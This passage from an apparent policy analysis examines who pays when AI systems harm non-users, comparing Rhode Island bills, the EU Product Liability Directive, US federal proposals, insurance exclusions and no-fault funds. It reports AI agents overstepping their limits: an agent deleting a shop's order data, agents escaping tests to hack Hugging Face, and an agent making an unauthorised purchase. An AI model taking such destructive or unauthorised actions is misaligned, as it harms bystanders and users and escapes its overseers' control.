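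Both defences are reasonable limits on a new form of strict liability. But the 2026 version also makes them "absolute" defences to liability under the common law and existing statutes. Suppose the self-driving car's developer had carelessly failed to install a cheap update that would have saved the child. Today the family could sue for negligence or for a defective product. Under the 2026 bill, the developer could defeat both claims by showing that the car drove as well as a careful human. The bill is intended to help victims, but it would leave this family worse off than they are under current law. The 2025 wording was better because it left other claims alone.

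The 2026 text has a drafting problem too. It keeps using the term "covered model", including in the defences, but no longer defines it.

Neither version would have helped Williams much. A person who looks at a blurry picture, names somebody as a possible match, and warns that it is only a lead probably isn't negligent. And the police, as the users, were careless themselves.

### A careless user with no money

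The 2026 bill applies only if the system's conduct was not "a consequence of negligence" by the user or by an intermediary that modified the system, which can leave a victim without compensation.

The electronics shop lost $100,000 when the restaurant owner's agent deleted the shop's order data. The developer was not careless, but the agent did something that would have been negligent in a human technician. The restaurant owner was slightly careless because he forgot to mention that he shared the server. Leaving aside the shop's missing backups, if the jury had to divide responsibility, it would put 95% on the developer and 5% on the restaurant owner, who has no money.

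| Rule | The shop collects |
|---|---|
| 2026 bill, if the restaurant owner had not been careless | $100,000 |
| 2026 bill, with the restaurant owner 5% responsible | $0 |
| Developer pays only its own share | $95,000 |
| Developer pays everything and may recover $5,000 from the restaurant owner | $100,000 |

The shop still has a valid claim against the restaurant owner, but that claim is worthless. The shop can also sue the developer for ordinary negligence, but it would have to prove carelessness, which the bill was supposed to make unnecessary. A court could soften the result by deciding that such a small lapse did not really cause the deletion, but the bill doesn't require it to.

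In effect, the bill revives the old rule of contributory negligence and applies it to somebody else's negligence. The shop loses its whole claim because of a mistake by a man it could not supervise. This departs from Rhode Island's own law, which uses comparative negligence and, in general, joint and several liability. The bill also gives developers the strongest form of the empty-chair defence, since they don't need to show that the user was mostly to blame.

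The same gap could arise in a case like Anthropic's. If a court counted a testing firm as an intermediary and found it had carelessly left the internet connection open, the developer would escape strict liability. The victim would have to prove the developer's own negligence, or hope that the testing firm could pay.

The 2025 version had a similar gap that was in one way worse. It excluded harm that the user could reasonably have *anticipated*, so it would have protected against fewer of these accidents as people learned that agents sometimes delete files.

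The bill could easily close this gap by holding the developer liable even when the user was careless, and letting the developer recover the user's share from the user. The developer would then bear the risk that the user can't pay, and could set its prices to cover that risk. The exception for users who *intend* harm could stay.

### The opponents

TechNet (2026), a network of American technology companies, asked the committee not to proceed with the 2026 bill, arguing that strict liability should apply only to inherently dangerous activities and would remove the incentive to invest in safety. But employers and manufacturers have long been liable for some harms even when they weren't careless. The argument about incentives is mostly wrong, because in Shavell's model strict liability gives companies a good reason to take care. TechNet's members may instead be worried about losing the protection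 from liability that companies get by meeting an official standard of care, which strict liability does remove.

TechNet's complaint about open models is much stronger. Because the new bill has no size threshold, a student who fine-tunes a small model and gives it away counts as a developer. If somebody else then uses the model without negligence and it hurts a stranger, the student could owe the whole loss. Unlike a large company, a student can't spread that cost across paying customers. Restoring the 2025 threshold would solve most of this. A large company that releases its models openly would still answer for uses it can't observe, but it does choose whether to release them.

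TechNet also says that the presumption about mental state treats software like a person. The clause uses human behaviour as a yardstick, which doesn't require anyone to believe that an AI system has intentions. Courts already attribute knowledge and intent to companies, which have no minds either. The objection is stronger where no person could do what the system did, because it is hard to say what state of mind one person would have had while doing the work of 700 agents at once.

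A similar difficulty affects the human standard of care, which TechNet calls unworkable for general-purpose models because they perform so many functions. But the bill applies the standard only to the function the system was performing when it caused the injury. A general-purpose model that is driving a car has to drive like a careful driver, whatever else it can do.

To prove causation under the bill, a claimant has to connect the injury to what the system did, such as deleting the files. Someone suing for negligence has to trace it back to a decision by the company. TechNet correctly says that tracing an injury to a specific development decision is exceptionally difficult, but this is a good reason to prefer the bill to the negligence rule TechNet recommends.

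The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2026), which represents 6,280 businesses, objects that developers can't see or control how others use their models. It argues that deployers are often better placed to understand the risks, and that each party should answer for the step it controls. Its letter describes the bill as covering only harm to non-users, which was true of the 2025 text but not of the new one.

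The coalition's principle works well for Detroit, where the police controlled what happened after the match. It works less well for agents, because a restaurant can decide which passwords to hand over but can't change an agent's tendency to work round obstacles. Anthropic is trying to reduce that tendency by changing how it trains its models, which only a developer can do. The principle therefore supports holding developers responsible for how their agents behave and deployers responsible for where they use those agents.

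The coalition may also have misjudged its members' interests. Most members probably use AI systems but don't build them. If an AI agent working for a small shop damages a stranger's business and the developer can't be made to pay, the stranger will sue the shop.

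## How do current laws and bills divide liability?

The Rhode Island bills would apply in one small state. Three other measures that matter to non-users are already law: the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, California's AB 316, and a Colorado statute that takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Congress has at least five proposals, none of which is law. Republican senator Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act with Democrat Dick Durbin in 2025 and the AI Agent Accountability Act with Democrat Chris Murphy in 2026. The Trump America AI Act, from Republican senator Marsha Blackburn, and the CLAIM Act, from Democratic representative Lori Trahan, are only discussion drafts. Two House Democrats and a Republican published only an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November 2026, while still seeking advice on the text.

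In the table, a dash means that press accounts of a proposal give no answer.

| Measure | Status | Can a non-user sue? | Who pays? | How do defendants split it? | What if the victim was careless? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | Law, for products marketed from 9 December 2026 | Yes, but companies can't | Manufacturer, or sometimes its importer or distributor | Joint and several liability | Court may reduce or refuse the award |
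| California AB 316 | Law | Only under existing law | Developer, modifier or user | Existing rules | Existing comparative negligence |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Law, from January 2027 | Only under existing discrimination law | Developer and deployer | By relative fault | No new rule |
| AI LEAD Act | Bill | Yes, though companies may not be able to | Mainly the developer | Each seems to pay for its own portion | No rule |
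| AI Agent Accountability Act | Bill | Probably, for hacking | Developer and operator | – | – |
| Trump America AI Act | Draft | Probably | Developer and some deployers | Joint and several liability | – |
| CLAIM Act | Draft | Yes | Developer | – | – |
| SAFE AI Act | Outline, November 2026 | Probably | Developer | – | – |

### Europe's product rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, including software. A voice-cloning website therefore probably counts as a product, though it probably would not under Britain's statute. The claimant doesn't have to be the buyer or the user. The test for a defect also suits bystanders because it depends on the safety that "a person is entitled to expect", whereas one of Florida's tests depends on what a consumer expects.

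The directive is limited mainly by the kinds of loss it covers, which are death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, loss of private data, and any financial losses that follow from these. A woman who becomes clinically depressed after somebody fakes nudes of her might have a claim against the maker of the tool. The couple in the fake-kidnapping case probably would not, because they lost only money. The electronics shop lost business data, which the directive doesn't cover. Only humans can claim, so a hacked company such as Hugging Face cannot.

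Under the European directive, companies liable for the same harm are jointly and severally liable, so a person the directive covers can recover full compensation from any one of them. A third party's part in the harm doesn't reduce what a company owes. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the driver's 67% share of the fault reduced the compensatory damages Tesla owed from $129 million to $42.6 million. Under the directive, Tesla would have owed the full $129 million, less any credit for the driver's settlement, and could then have tried to recover the driver's share from him.

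A court may reduce or refuse an award because of the victim's own fault. The directive doesn't specify how much fault justifies either, which seems to leave the details to each country's law.

A rule that removes the empty-chair defence gives companies a stronger reason to blame the victim. Suppose a pedestrian suffers a €100,000 injury, and a judge assigns 20% of the fault to the maker of a self-driving system, 60% to the person in the driving seat and 20% to the pedestrian. Under several liability the maker pays €20,000, and it gains nothing by shifting blame from the driver to the pedestrian unless her share becomes large enough to bar her from recovering damages. Under the directive it pays €80,000, and each percentage point of fault it shifts from the driver to the pedestrian saves it €1,000.

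The directive also helps victims who lack access to a company's internal information. Once a claimant shows that the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company fails to, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The company can try to rebut these presumptions.

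Companies can still escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence could matter a lot for AI, since a developer might well argue it about an agent's strange behaviour. But the relevant time includes any period when the product was still under the manufacturer's control, so a developer that keeps updating its model can't rely only on what people knew at launch.

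Products that reached the market before 9 December 2026 stay under the old rules from 1985. Nobody can use a directive directly against a private company, so victims also depend on their own country passing a law to implement it. Countries must do this by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have made it easier to obtain evidence about high-risk AI systems and to prove that a company's fault had led to the harm. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. People and companies whose losses fall outside the product rules therefore have to rely on national negligence law without that help.

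### California and Colorado

California's AB 316 bars people who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system acted autonomously, according to Humanoid Liability, a website about AI liability law. Defendants can still argue that the system didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, that they took ordinary care, or that the claimant shares the fault.

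Few courts would have accepted "the AI did it" as a defense even without the law. The law also still lets a company make nearly the same argument, that nobody could have foreseen what its agent would do. It may be more useful with jurors. Many of Nguyen and colleagues' mock jurors blamed the AI system, and the law gives a judge a reason to tell jurors not to do that. But it doesn't direct them to blame the company instead, so they could still put some of the blame on the victim.

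Colorado's law covers automated tools that help make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire. A rejected job applicant is a non-user because the employer runs the tool. According to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, the law creates no new right for individuals to sue, but it sets rules for how courts allocate fault when someone sues a developer or deployer for unlawful discrimination under other laws.

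Colorado's new law on automated decision-making requires courts to divide fault according to relative responsibility. According to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision Making Technology*, a developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed or agreed to by contract. Deployers are responsible for their own conduct, including uses the developer did not intend. The law also limits contracts that would excuse a company from paying for its own discrimination.

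This is close to the Rhode Island Business Coalition's principle that each party should answer for the step it controls, and it works fairly well for hiring. If an employer uses a tool designed to rank salesmen to choose nurses, the employer made the mistake. It works less well when one party can't pay, because the law doesn't extend joint and several liability beyond what existing law allows. If a court assigns 60% of a $100,000 loss to a bankrupt developer and applies several liability, the applicant collects $40,000. Few defendants will be able to argue that the applicant was careless, since discrimination doesn't result from an applicant's failure to take care.

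The statute replaces a stricter one from 2024 that never took effect. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, it drops the duty of reasonable care that the earlier act imposed on developers and deployers. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, the attorney general must first give the company 60 days to fix the problem, if a fix is possible. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, criticises the loss of the duty of care in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*. The criticism seems fair, because a duty of care applies before anybody is hurt, whereas a rule for splitting fault helps only victims who discover the discrimination and can afford to sue.

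### Lawsuits instead of rules

The Trump administration would rather rely on liability than write new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, who used to run White House AI policy, both think existing liability law would work better (Eastland, 2026, *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). Bessent told Congress in September that the way to guarantee safety is to make creators "liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

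That is hard to reconcile with a framework that the White House published earlier in 2026. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability*, the framework recommended against state laws that would make developers liable when somebody else uses their models illegally. The Fulcrum reports that the framework also advised Congress to avoid open-ended liability. The two positions are consistent if developers are liable for what their systems do unprompted but not for what criminals do with them. In that case, the Tumbler Ridge families could lose their claims against OpenAI, and the women whom Grok undressed in images might be able to sue only the users.

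Lawyers doubt that current law is enough even for unprompted harm. The main American hacking statute requires intent, which is hard to prove when an agent acted on its own. Gabriel Weil, now at the University of Houston, warns in Stanciuc's article that agents could do things that would be crimes for a human while "no one could be liable under current law". His warning applies mainly where the company was careful. If somebody left a test environment connected to the internet by mistake, a victim who suffered a loss the law recognises can already sue for negligence. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) proposes changing the law so that companies are liable for what their systems do.

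Ben Hayum, a researcher at a Washington think tank, told Eastland that the law doesn't yet establish whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share responsibility for the instructions they give.

On 9 October the administration's new Super Intelligence Force told companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm, and threatened unspecified consequences if they didn't. Lawsuits can't replace a duty to report, so the warning weakens the case for relying on existing law.

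### In Congress

*AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that the AI Agent Accountability Act would make the developers and operators of agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking. Stanciuc reports that developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. That would avoid the problem of intent, because failing to set a limit is a form of carelessness, but somebody would still have to show what a reasonable limit was. The bill might not help the electronics shop, since the agent that wiped its files had a valid password.

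The CLAIM Act would go further for non-users. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, and Stanciuc adds that it would hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. In that respect it resembles the Rhode Island bills. The SAFE AI Act is mainly about safety frameworks, incident reports and government oversight. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) states that the act would include civil penalties and let states adopt stronger protections. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that the act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

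The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* is much more detailed. A claimant could sue a developer for careless design, for inadequate warnings, for breaking an express promise about the system, or because a defect made it unreasonably dangerous. The defect claim is a form of strict liability, and the claimant doesn't need a contract with the developer. Unlike the European directive, the bill covers financial and reputational injury, so it could reach the couple's lost $100,000. It also counts a system's unexpected skills and behaviours as part of its design, so a developer could hardly argue that it never designed its agent to delete files.

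The bill does not make clear whether a company could sue. It defines a claimant as any person, including a corporation, and the heading of its main section refers to harm to a "business or consumer". But the clause that creates the right to sue mentions only individuals, classes of individuals and government lawyers. The claims about design and dangerous defects depend on the state of the product when the developer sold or distributed it, so they are hard to apply to agents that escape from a company's own tests.

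Deployers get much lighter treatment. They are liable in the same way as developers only if they substantially modify a system or intentionally misuse it. Otherwise a court must dismiss the deployer from the case on request, as long as the developer is in the case, within the court's jurisdiction and able to pay. If the developer is insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction, the deployer may have to pay what the developer would have owed. The bill's definition of a deployer includes anyone who uses an AI system, so the restaurant owner would count as one.

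This makes sense for a faulty design, since a restaurant can't redesign an agent, but less sense when the deployer was careless. A pharmacy that used a face-recognition tool as intended but never trained its staff to check the matches would escape the new federal claim. Customers might still be able to sue it under state law, which the bill mostly preserves. A developer that looks solvent when the judge dismisses the deployer could also go bankrupt before the verdict. The bill seems to allow for this by pausing its four-year time limit during the case, which may let the claimant sue the deployer again.

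When a developer and a deployer are both at fault, the bill says each can be "jointly and severally liable", but only for the portion of the harm that its own conduct caused. That reads more like several liability. If a deployer with no money caused 40% of a $100,000 loss by intentionally misusing a system, and the developer caused the other 60%, the victim could collect the full $100,000 from the developer under ordinary joint and several liability, but only $60,000 under a literal reading of the bill.

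The bill also has no rule for claimants who are partly at fault. A court might apply the rule of whichever state's law would otherwise govern. Someone 1% at fault could then recover 99% of the loss in California and nothing in Alabama, although the bill's stated aims include more predictable results.

One helpful provision would void terms of service that limit where or how people can sue over these harms. xAI relied on such terms when it tried to make Ashley St. Clair bring her deepfake case in Texas.

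Blackburn's draft has similar liability provisions. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), they include joint and several liability where a developer and a deployer both contributed to the harm. The draft's rules on digital replicas could matter more to the influencer. They would give everyone a federal property right in their voice and appearance, with damages of up to $750,000 for each work that contains an unauthorised copy. She could sue the fan for the fake recordings themselves, whichever one the scammer had played, though the fan may not have the money to pay. The draft would also repeal Section 230 after two years, exposing websites to more claims over what their users post.

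### The cost argument

Opponents of these bills mostly argue that they would slow a valuable industry. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that the AI LEAD Act and another Hawley bill would set back American AI and the economy. The National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) reports criticism that the Act's standards are too vague, and doubts that lawyers can identify a defect "at the time of sale" in a system that keeps learning.

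It also points out that the Act would apply to any lawsuit filed after it passed, even over harm that happened before then. This is a good objection, because liability encourages companies to take precautions, and they can't take precautions against harm that has already happened. A supporter could still defend the provision as fair to existing victims.

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, has proposed protecting developers when trained professionals use their tools. Her office argued that current rules expose developers to "unbounded legal risk", NBC News reports. The protection would not cover reckless or wilful misconduct. If a doctor ignores an obvious error by an AI system, it is reasonable for the doctor to pay. But if the developer was careless and the doctor could not have spotted the error, the patient, who never used the system, bears the loss, because the doctor did nothing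 wrong and the developer is protected.

In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Sen. Josh Hawley's office, Durbin responds to the objection that liability would hurt innovation. He says companies can keep innovating but will design more safely if victims can sue. Neither side offers much evidence about how large the costs would be. A more persuasive reply is that an injury has a cost whatever the law says, and protecting the developer only moves that cost to somebody else.

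The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, says liability often falls on small companies because leading developers use contracts to pass it to firms that can't test or repair the underlying model. It has published two model bills for states. One would impose strict liability only for catastrophic harm caused by the most powerful systems, so it would spare small developers but wouldn't cover ordinary victims like the electronics shop. The other, on product liability, would void contracts that pass a leading developer's liability to others. The institute says this bill could make developers, distributors and deployers jointly and severally liable to the victim, with each one's final share based on its contribution to the harm.

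### Models that anyone can download

The industry's case is stronger for open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. The developer can't see what people do with the copies, switch them off or force anyone to install a safer version. If developers are liable for everything those copies do, they may stop releasing open-weight models, and researchers and small firms would lose a cheap alternative to the big companies' products.

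The European directive exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. A student who fine-tunes a model and gives it away is therefore exempt, but a company that builds the student's model into a product it sells is liable for the model's defects. A company that gives a model away as part of its business is not exempt either. Someone harmed by a criminal using a free copy may have nobody to sue, but the exemption mostly protects people who couldn't have paid much in damages anyway.

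The AI LEAD Act has no such exemption. It does excuse developers from strict liability for harm caused solely by a substantial modification, which might include removing a model's safeguards. But a change counts only if the developer didn't authorise it and couldn't reasonably have anticipated it. It is well known that people strip the safeguards from open models, so developers of those models could lose this protection when someone does.

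Three Harvard researchers, Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, suggest borrowing from medieval animal law. English law made people answer for their dangerous dogs, tolerated wild foxes and had wolves killed (Farrar, 2026, *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*). In the researchers' analogy, a low-risk open model that thousands of developers have changed is like a fox because it has no single owner to hold responsible, though a creator who released it maliciously or with extreme carelessness could still be liable. High-risk systems that nobody controls are like wolves.

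The comparison is useful because it separates how dangerous a system is from whether anyone can be held responsible for it. But Farrar's example of a wolf, the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face, looks wrong. OpenAI identified them as its own within five days, so they were more like dangerous dogs that had escaped, and a rule for ownerless systems should not excuse owners who lose control.

### A reason not to look

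In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan accepts that negligence law should govern the development of advanced AI for now, but argues that no form of liability is enough on its own. He prefers negligence to strict liability partly because it takes better account of benefits to people other than the developer. He would strengthen negligence law in two ways. Developers would owe a duty over financial and emotional harm when a model behaves much like a human who commits a serious wrong. A claimant could also get to a jury without further proof of what the developer did wrong if the model's behaviour resembled a crime or clearly violated legitimate expectations of safety.

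Both changes would help a company that an agent had hacked. The company could claim for purely financial losses, and like the Codlings in the Chrysler case, it wouldn't need to identify the specific defect in the agent. It would still get nothing if the jury decided that the developer had been careful. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, questions whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk that agents pose to third parties.

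Ramakrishnan's deeper worry is that liability, even strict liability, gives AI developers who expect to be sued a reason not to investigate what could go wrong with their systems or disclose what they find. Because society depends on developers to discover these risks, he calls liability on its own "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse".

In a hypothetical example, a company's agents will cause ten break-ins, each costing the victim $10 million. If the company keeps poor records, victims will trace one break-in to it, and it will pay $10 million. If it investigates properly, it can prevent five of the ten, but its records will let victims trace 90% of the remaining harm, so it will expect to pay $45 million. Investigating would prevent $50 million of harm but increase the company's expected liability by $35 million. Strict liability doesn't change the result, because a company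 can't be made to pay for harm that nobody connects to it.

The argument is weaker for accidents that everyone notices. After a fatal crash, the victims know whose car it was, and the carmaker gains more from finding the flaw before another crash. Companies also sometimes investigate when they could have kept quiet. Anthropic searched its own records and told organisations about break-ins they hadn't noticed, though only after the Hugging Face attack had put every developer under scrutiny.

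Europe's presumption against companies that withhold evidence helps only partly, because a victim has to know whom to sue before a court can order anything. Ramakrishnan wants government bodies or neutral outside experts to have the power to make sure developers investigate and reduce the risks. Of the five proposals in Congress, the SAFE AI Act seems closest to this. According to Transformer, it would combine liability to third parties with government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

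## Can victims be paid without a finding of fault?

Under all of these laws and bills, a victim still needs a defendant they can identify, afford to sue and collect from. Many non-users have no such defendant, so some writers want a fund or an insurer to pay them without determining who was at fault.

### Claims that pay nothing

Deborah Del Mastro's $5,400 went to Mexico, to a man nobody has publicly named, and a California judgment would be of little use against him. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) argues that research on responsible AI has focused on preventing harm and neglected how to compensate people afterwards, especially when the harm crosses borders.

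Even if the scammer lived in the next town, $5,400 might not justify a lawsuit. A lawyer charging $300 an hour would use it up in 18 hours. One who worked for a third of the award would earn $1,800 if she won and nothing if she lost.

Defendants also run out of money, as the restaurant owner and Character.AI did. Suing the AI system would not help even if the law allowed it, because AI systems "have no pockets from which to pay" (Lior, 2024, *Holding AI Accountable*).

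The couple in the fake-kidnapping case had a solvent defendant, the AI company, but couldn't prove that the scammer had used its recording. When nobody knows whose AI did the damage, Lior suggests market share liability. California's Supreme Court devised this rule in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) for women who had developed cancer because their mothers took a drug called DES during pregnancy. The women could not tell which company had made the pills, so each company they sued had to pay according to its share of the market. Under this rule, a voice-cloning company with 30% of the market would pay $30,000 of a $100,000 loss.

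Unlike DES pills, voice-cloning tools are not all alike. Under the rule, a company that checks whether its users have permission to copy a voice would pay at the same rate as one that only makes them tick a box. The rule also would not help the couple, because most of the fan's recordings came from software that wasn't AI.

### Workers' compensation and vaccine injuries

Suppose a warehouse worker catches her hand in a conveyor belt, reports the injury to her employer and sees a doctor. To receive workers' compensation, she has to show that the injury arose out of her work and happened in the course of it. Nobody has to establish fault, such as whether the belt lacked a guard or whether she was looking at her phone. The employer's insurer then pays her medical bills and usually two-thirds of her lost wages, up to a weekly maximum. She may also get a fixed sum for permanent damage to the hand.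 If the insurer refuses to pay, a state agency or a specialist judge decides the claim.

Most American states adopted workers' compensation between 1911 and 1920 as a bargain. Workers gave up the right to sue their employers for full damages, and employers gave up defences such as contributory negligence, which had defeated many claims. A worker injured by a conveyor can still sue the company that made it.

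Congress created the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program in 1986, after lawsuits had driven several manufacturers out of the market. A family files a petition against the federal government in a special court, and government doctors review the medical records. If the injury appears in an official table and began within the time listed there, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it, unless the government proves another cause. For any other injury, the family must prove that the vaccine caused it. A court official called a special master decides the claim.

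| | Workers' compensation | Vaccine programme |
|---|---|---|
| Who funds it? | Employers, mostly through insurance premiums | Vaccine buyers, through a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease it prevents |
| What must the claimant show? | The injury came from work | A listed injury within the listed time, or proof that the vaccine caused the injury |
| What is limited? | Lost wages; there is nothing for pain | $250,000 for pain and suffering, and $250,000 for a death |
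| Can the claimant sue? | Not the employer, with narrow exceptions | Only after going through the programme, and not over the vaccine's design |
| Does the claimant's carelessness matter? | No, though misconduct such as drunkenness can | No |

Both schemes pay victims without deciding who was at fault, but they must still determine what caused the harm, which can be just as hard. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2014 that vaccine claims filed since 1999 had taken more than five years on average to resolve.

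An AI fund would have the same difficulty. If it paid only for harm that AI had caused, the couple would lose again for lack of proof. The fund would need something like the vaccine table, such as a presumption that any convincing fake of a real person's voice came from an AI system. Some people would then collect for fakes made without AI, but that seems tolerable.

### The Haykel report

*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, compares three ways of dealing with harm from AI agents. The stick is ordinary liability, the carrot is immunity from lawsuits for developers who accept safeguards such as outside audits, and the net is a no-fault fund.

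A 2025 California bill, SB 813, shows how the incentive would work. Private bodies licensed by the state's attorney general would certify developers, and certified developers would gain a defence against claims for personal injury and property damage. Haykel worries that these bodies would compete for developers' business by being lenient, and that an audit could be out of date within months.

Non-users also have reason to object because they would lose their claims in exchange for an audit they had no part in choosing. One of the narrower shields Haykel describes avoids this. It would protect a developer only against customers who chose to use its system, and non-users could still sue. That seems the right limit, since non-users can't bargain over the risk.

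With a no-fault fund, officials would check only that the harm had happened and that the fund covers that type of harm, then pay according to a published schedule. This suits small losses best. In one of the report's examples, an OpenAI agent spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission. The reporter was a user, but a non-user who lost that much would be just as unlikely to sue.

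Haykel acknowledges that nobody has enough data on AI harm to set the contributions. Haykel also warns that the safest developers might stay out of a voluntary fund to avoid subsidising the others, and that developers who knew the fund would pay might spend less on safety. The report suggests a national incident-reporting system and small pilot schemes, such as one covering unauthorised payments by AI financial agents.

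*The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2019) had earlier proposed a narrower fund, limited to harm that nobody could have foreseen, because ordinary liability can't assign responsibility for such harm. That fund would not help victims of voice cloning, since it is now well known that scammers clone voices.

Britain already has a working model for scams. Under rules that took effect in October 2024, banks must reimburse up to £85,000 to most customers whom a fraudster tricks into sending money. The sending and receiving banks split the cost equally, and the customer doesn't have to show that either bank was careless. The rules cover only payments within the UK, so they would not have covered a transfer like Del Mastro's.

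### Insurance that covers less and less

Compulsory insurance is a more modest reform that usually leaves the rules on fault alone but makes sure that someone can pay. In 1927, Massachusetts became the first state to require liability insurance for cars, and every other state except New Hampshire eventually followed, according to Allen's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026).

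Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must pay the injured person even if nobody was at fault. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. It can also reduce the payment if the injured person was careless, so a pedestrian might still have to defend her own conduct.

American insurers are moving away from covering AI. As Lyons (2026) explains in *Arising Out of AI?*, until recently most business policies did not mention AI, so they covered it by default. Insurance lawyers call this "silent AI". In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy forms, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation.

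The insurer W.R. Berkley has an even broader exclusion, covering "any actual or alleged use" of AI, in its policies for company directors and professional errors. Allen points out that the insurer could refuse cover if a claimant merely alleged that AI was involved. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned of "real confusion and uncertainty" from broad exclusions (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

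It isn't clear how far insurers have retreated from covering AI. Allen counts more than 60 insurers that asked state regulators to approve AI exclusions in 2026, and says regulators approved over 80% of requests. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, from the insurance agents' association Big “I”, gives an approval rate of just over 41% for the first months of the year. Less than 1% were rejected, so many requests were probably still waiting for a decision.

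Insurers also don't always use the exclusions they ask for. AIG told a regulator that it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions immediately, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. Insurance Journal (2026) reported in July that nobody yet knew how widely insurers would use the standard exclusions, and that no leading court case had tested them.

These exclusions can cost non-users money. Suppose a café uses AI to write a social media post that falsely accuses a neighbour of theft, and she wins $80,000 for defamation. In the past, the café's ordinary liability policy would probably have covered this. If the policy now excludes generative AI, she can collect only what the café itself can pay.

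Insurers are understandably cautious, because one flaw in a popular model could produce thousands of claims at once and past losses are a poor guide to the size of future ones. Allen cites losses ranging from 812 Canadian dollars, for a wrong answer from Air Canada's chatbot, to $1.5 billion, for Anthropic's copyright settlement. Specialist AI policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million, and OpenAI reportedly has only about $300 million of cover. A law requiring companies to buy insurance achieves little if no insurer will sell it to them.

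In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) proposes compulsory insurance for the leading AI developers, but only for catastrophic harm. A specialised insurer, ideally owned jointly by the developers, would charge each one according to its risk and monitor its conduct. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though the company did not fund the research. Trout argues that insurers do most to reduce harm when the victims are not a company's customers, because customers already put pressure on companies by going elsewhere. But this argument applies mainly to disasters, so the proposal offers little to someone who has lost $5,400.

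The Future of Life Institute thinks the worst failures could cause losses larger than any insurer can pay. Allen wants the government to back insurers against such losses, as it does for terrorism. That would keep insurance available, but companies that expect a rescue have less reason to be careful.

### What a fund would pay, and to whom

A fund is attractive because nobody would need to ask why the influencer posted videos or why her husband didn't phone her. But eligibility rules can raise the same kind of questions, as they do in crime-victim compensation when officials refuse a claim because of the victim's conduct. Britain's rules let banks refuse to reimburse fraud victims who were grossly negligent, unless they were vulnerable. An AI fund might similarly turn away people who had no family password or who took too long to report the fraud.

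An eligibility rule can be harsher than comparative negligence. A jury that disapproved of the husband might cut the award by 20%, while an official applying such a rule would pay nothing.

Claims need some checks, because people could stage a fake kidnapping call and seek compensation for money they never lost. A reasonable compromise is to follow the US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which refuses payment only to the extent that the claimant's gross negligence or wilful misconduct caused the loss.

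Funds also tend to pay less than courts. Workers' compensation pays nothing for distress, which is the main harm to a woman when someone fakes a nude of her. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, Tesla's share of the damages for the parents' loss alone was $19.5 million, while the vaccine programme pays at most $250,000 for a death. If a fund on those terms had replaced the parents' right to sue, Tesla would have benefited most. The couple in the kidnapping case would give up much less, since their claim against the AI company was nearly worthless. Victims should therefore be able to see the fund's offer before deciding whether to sue.

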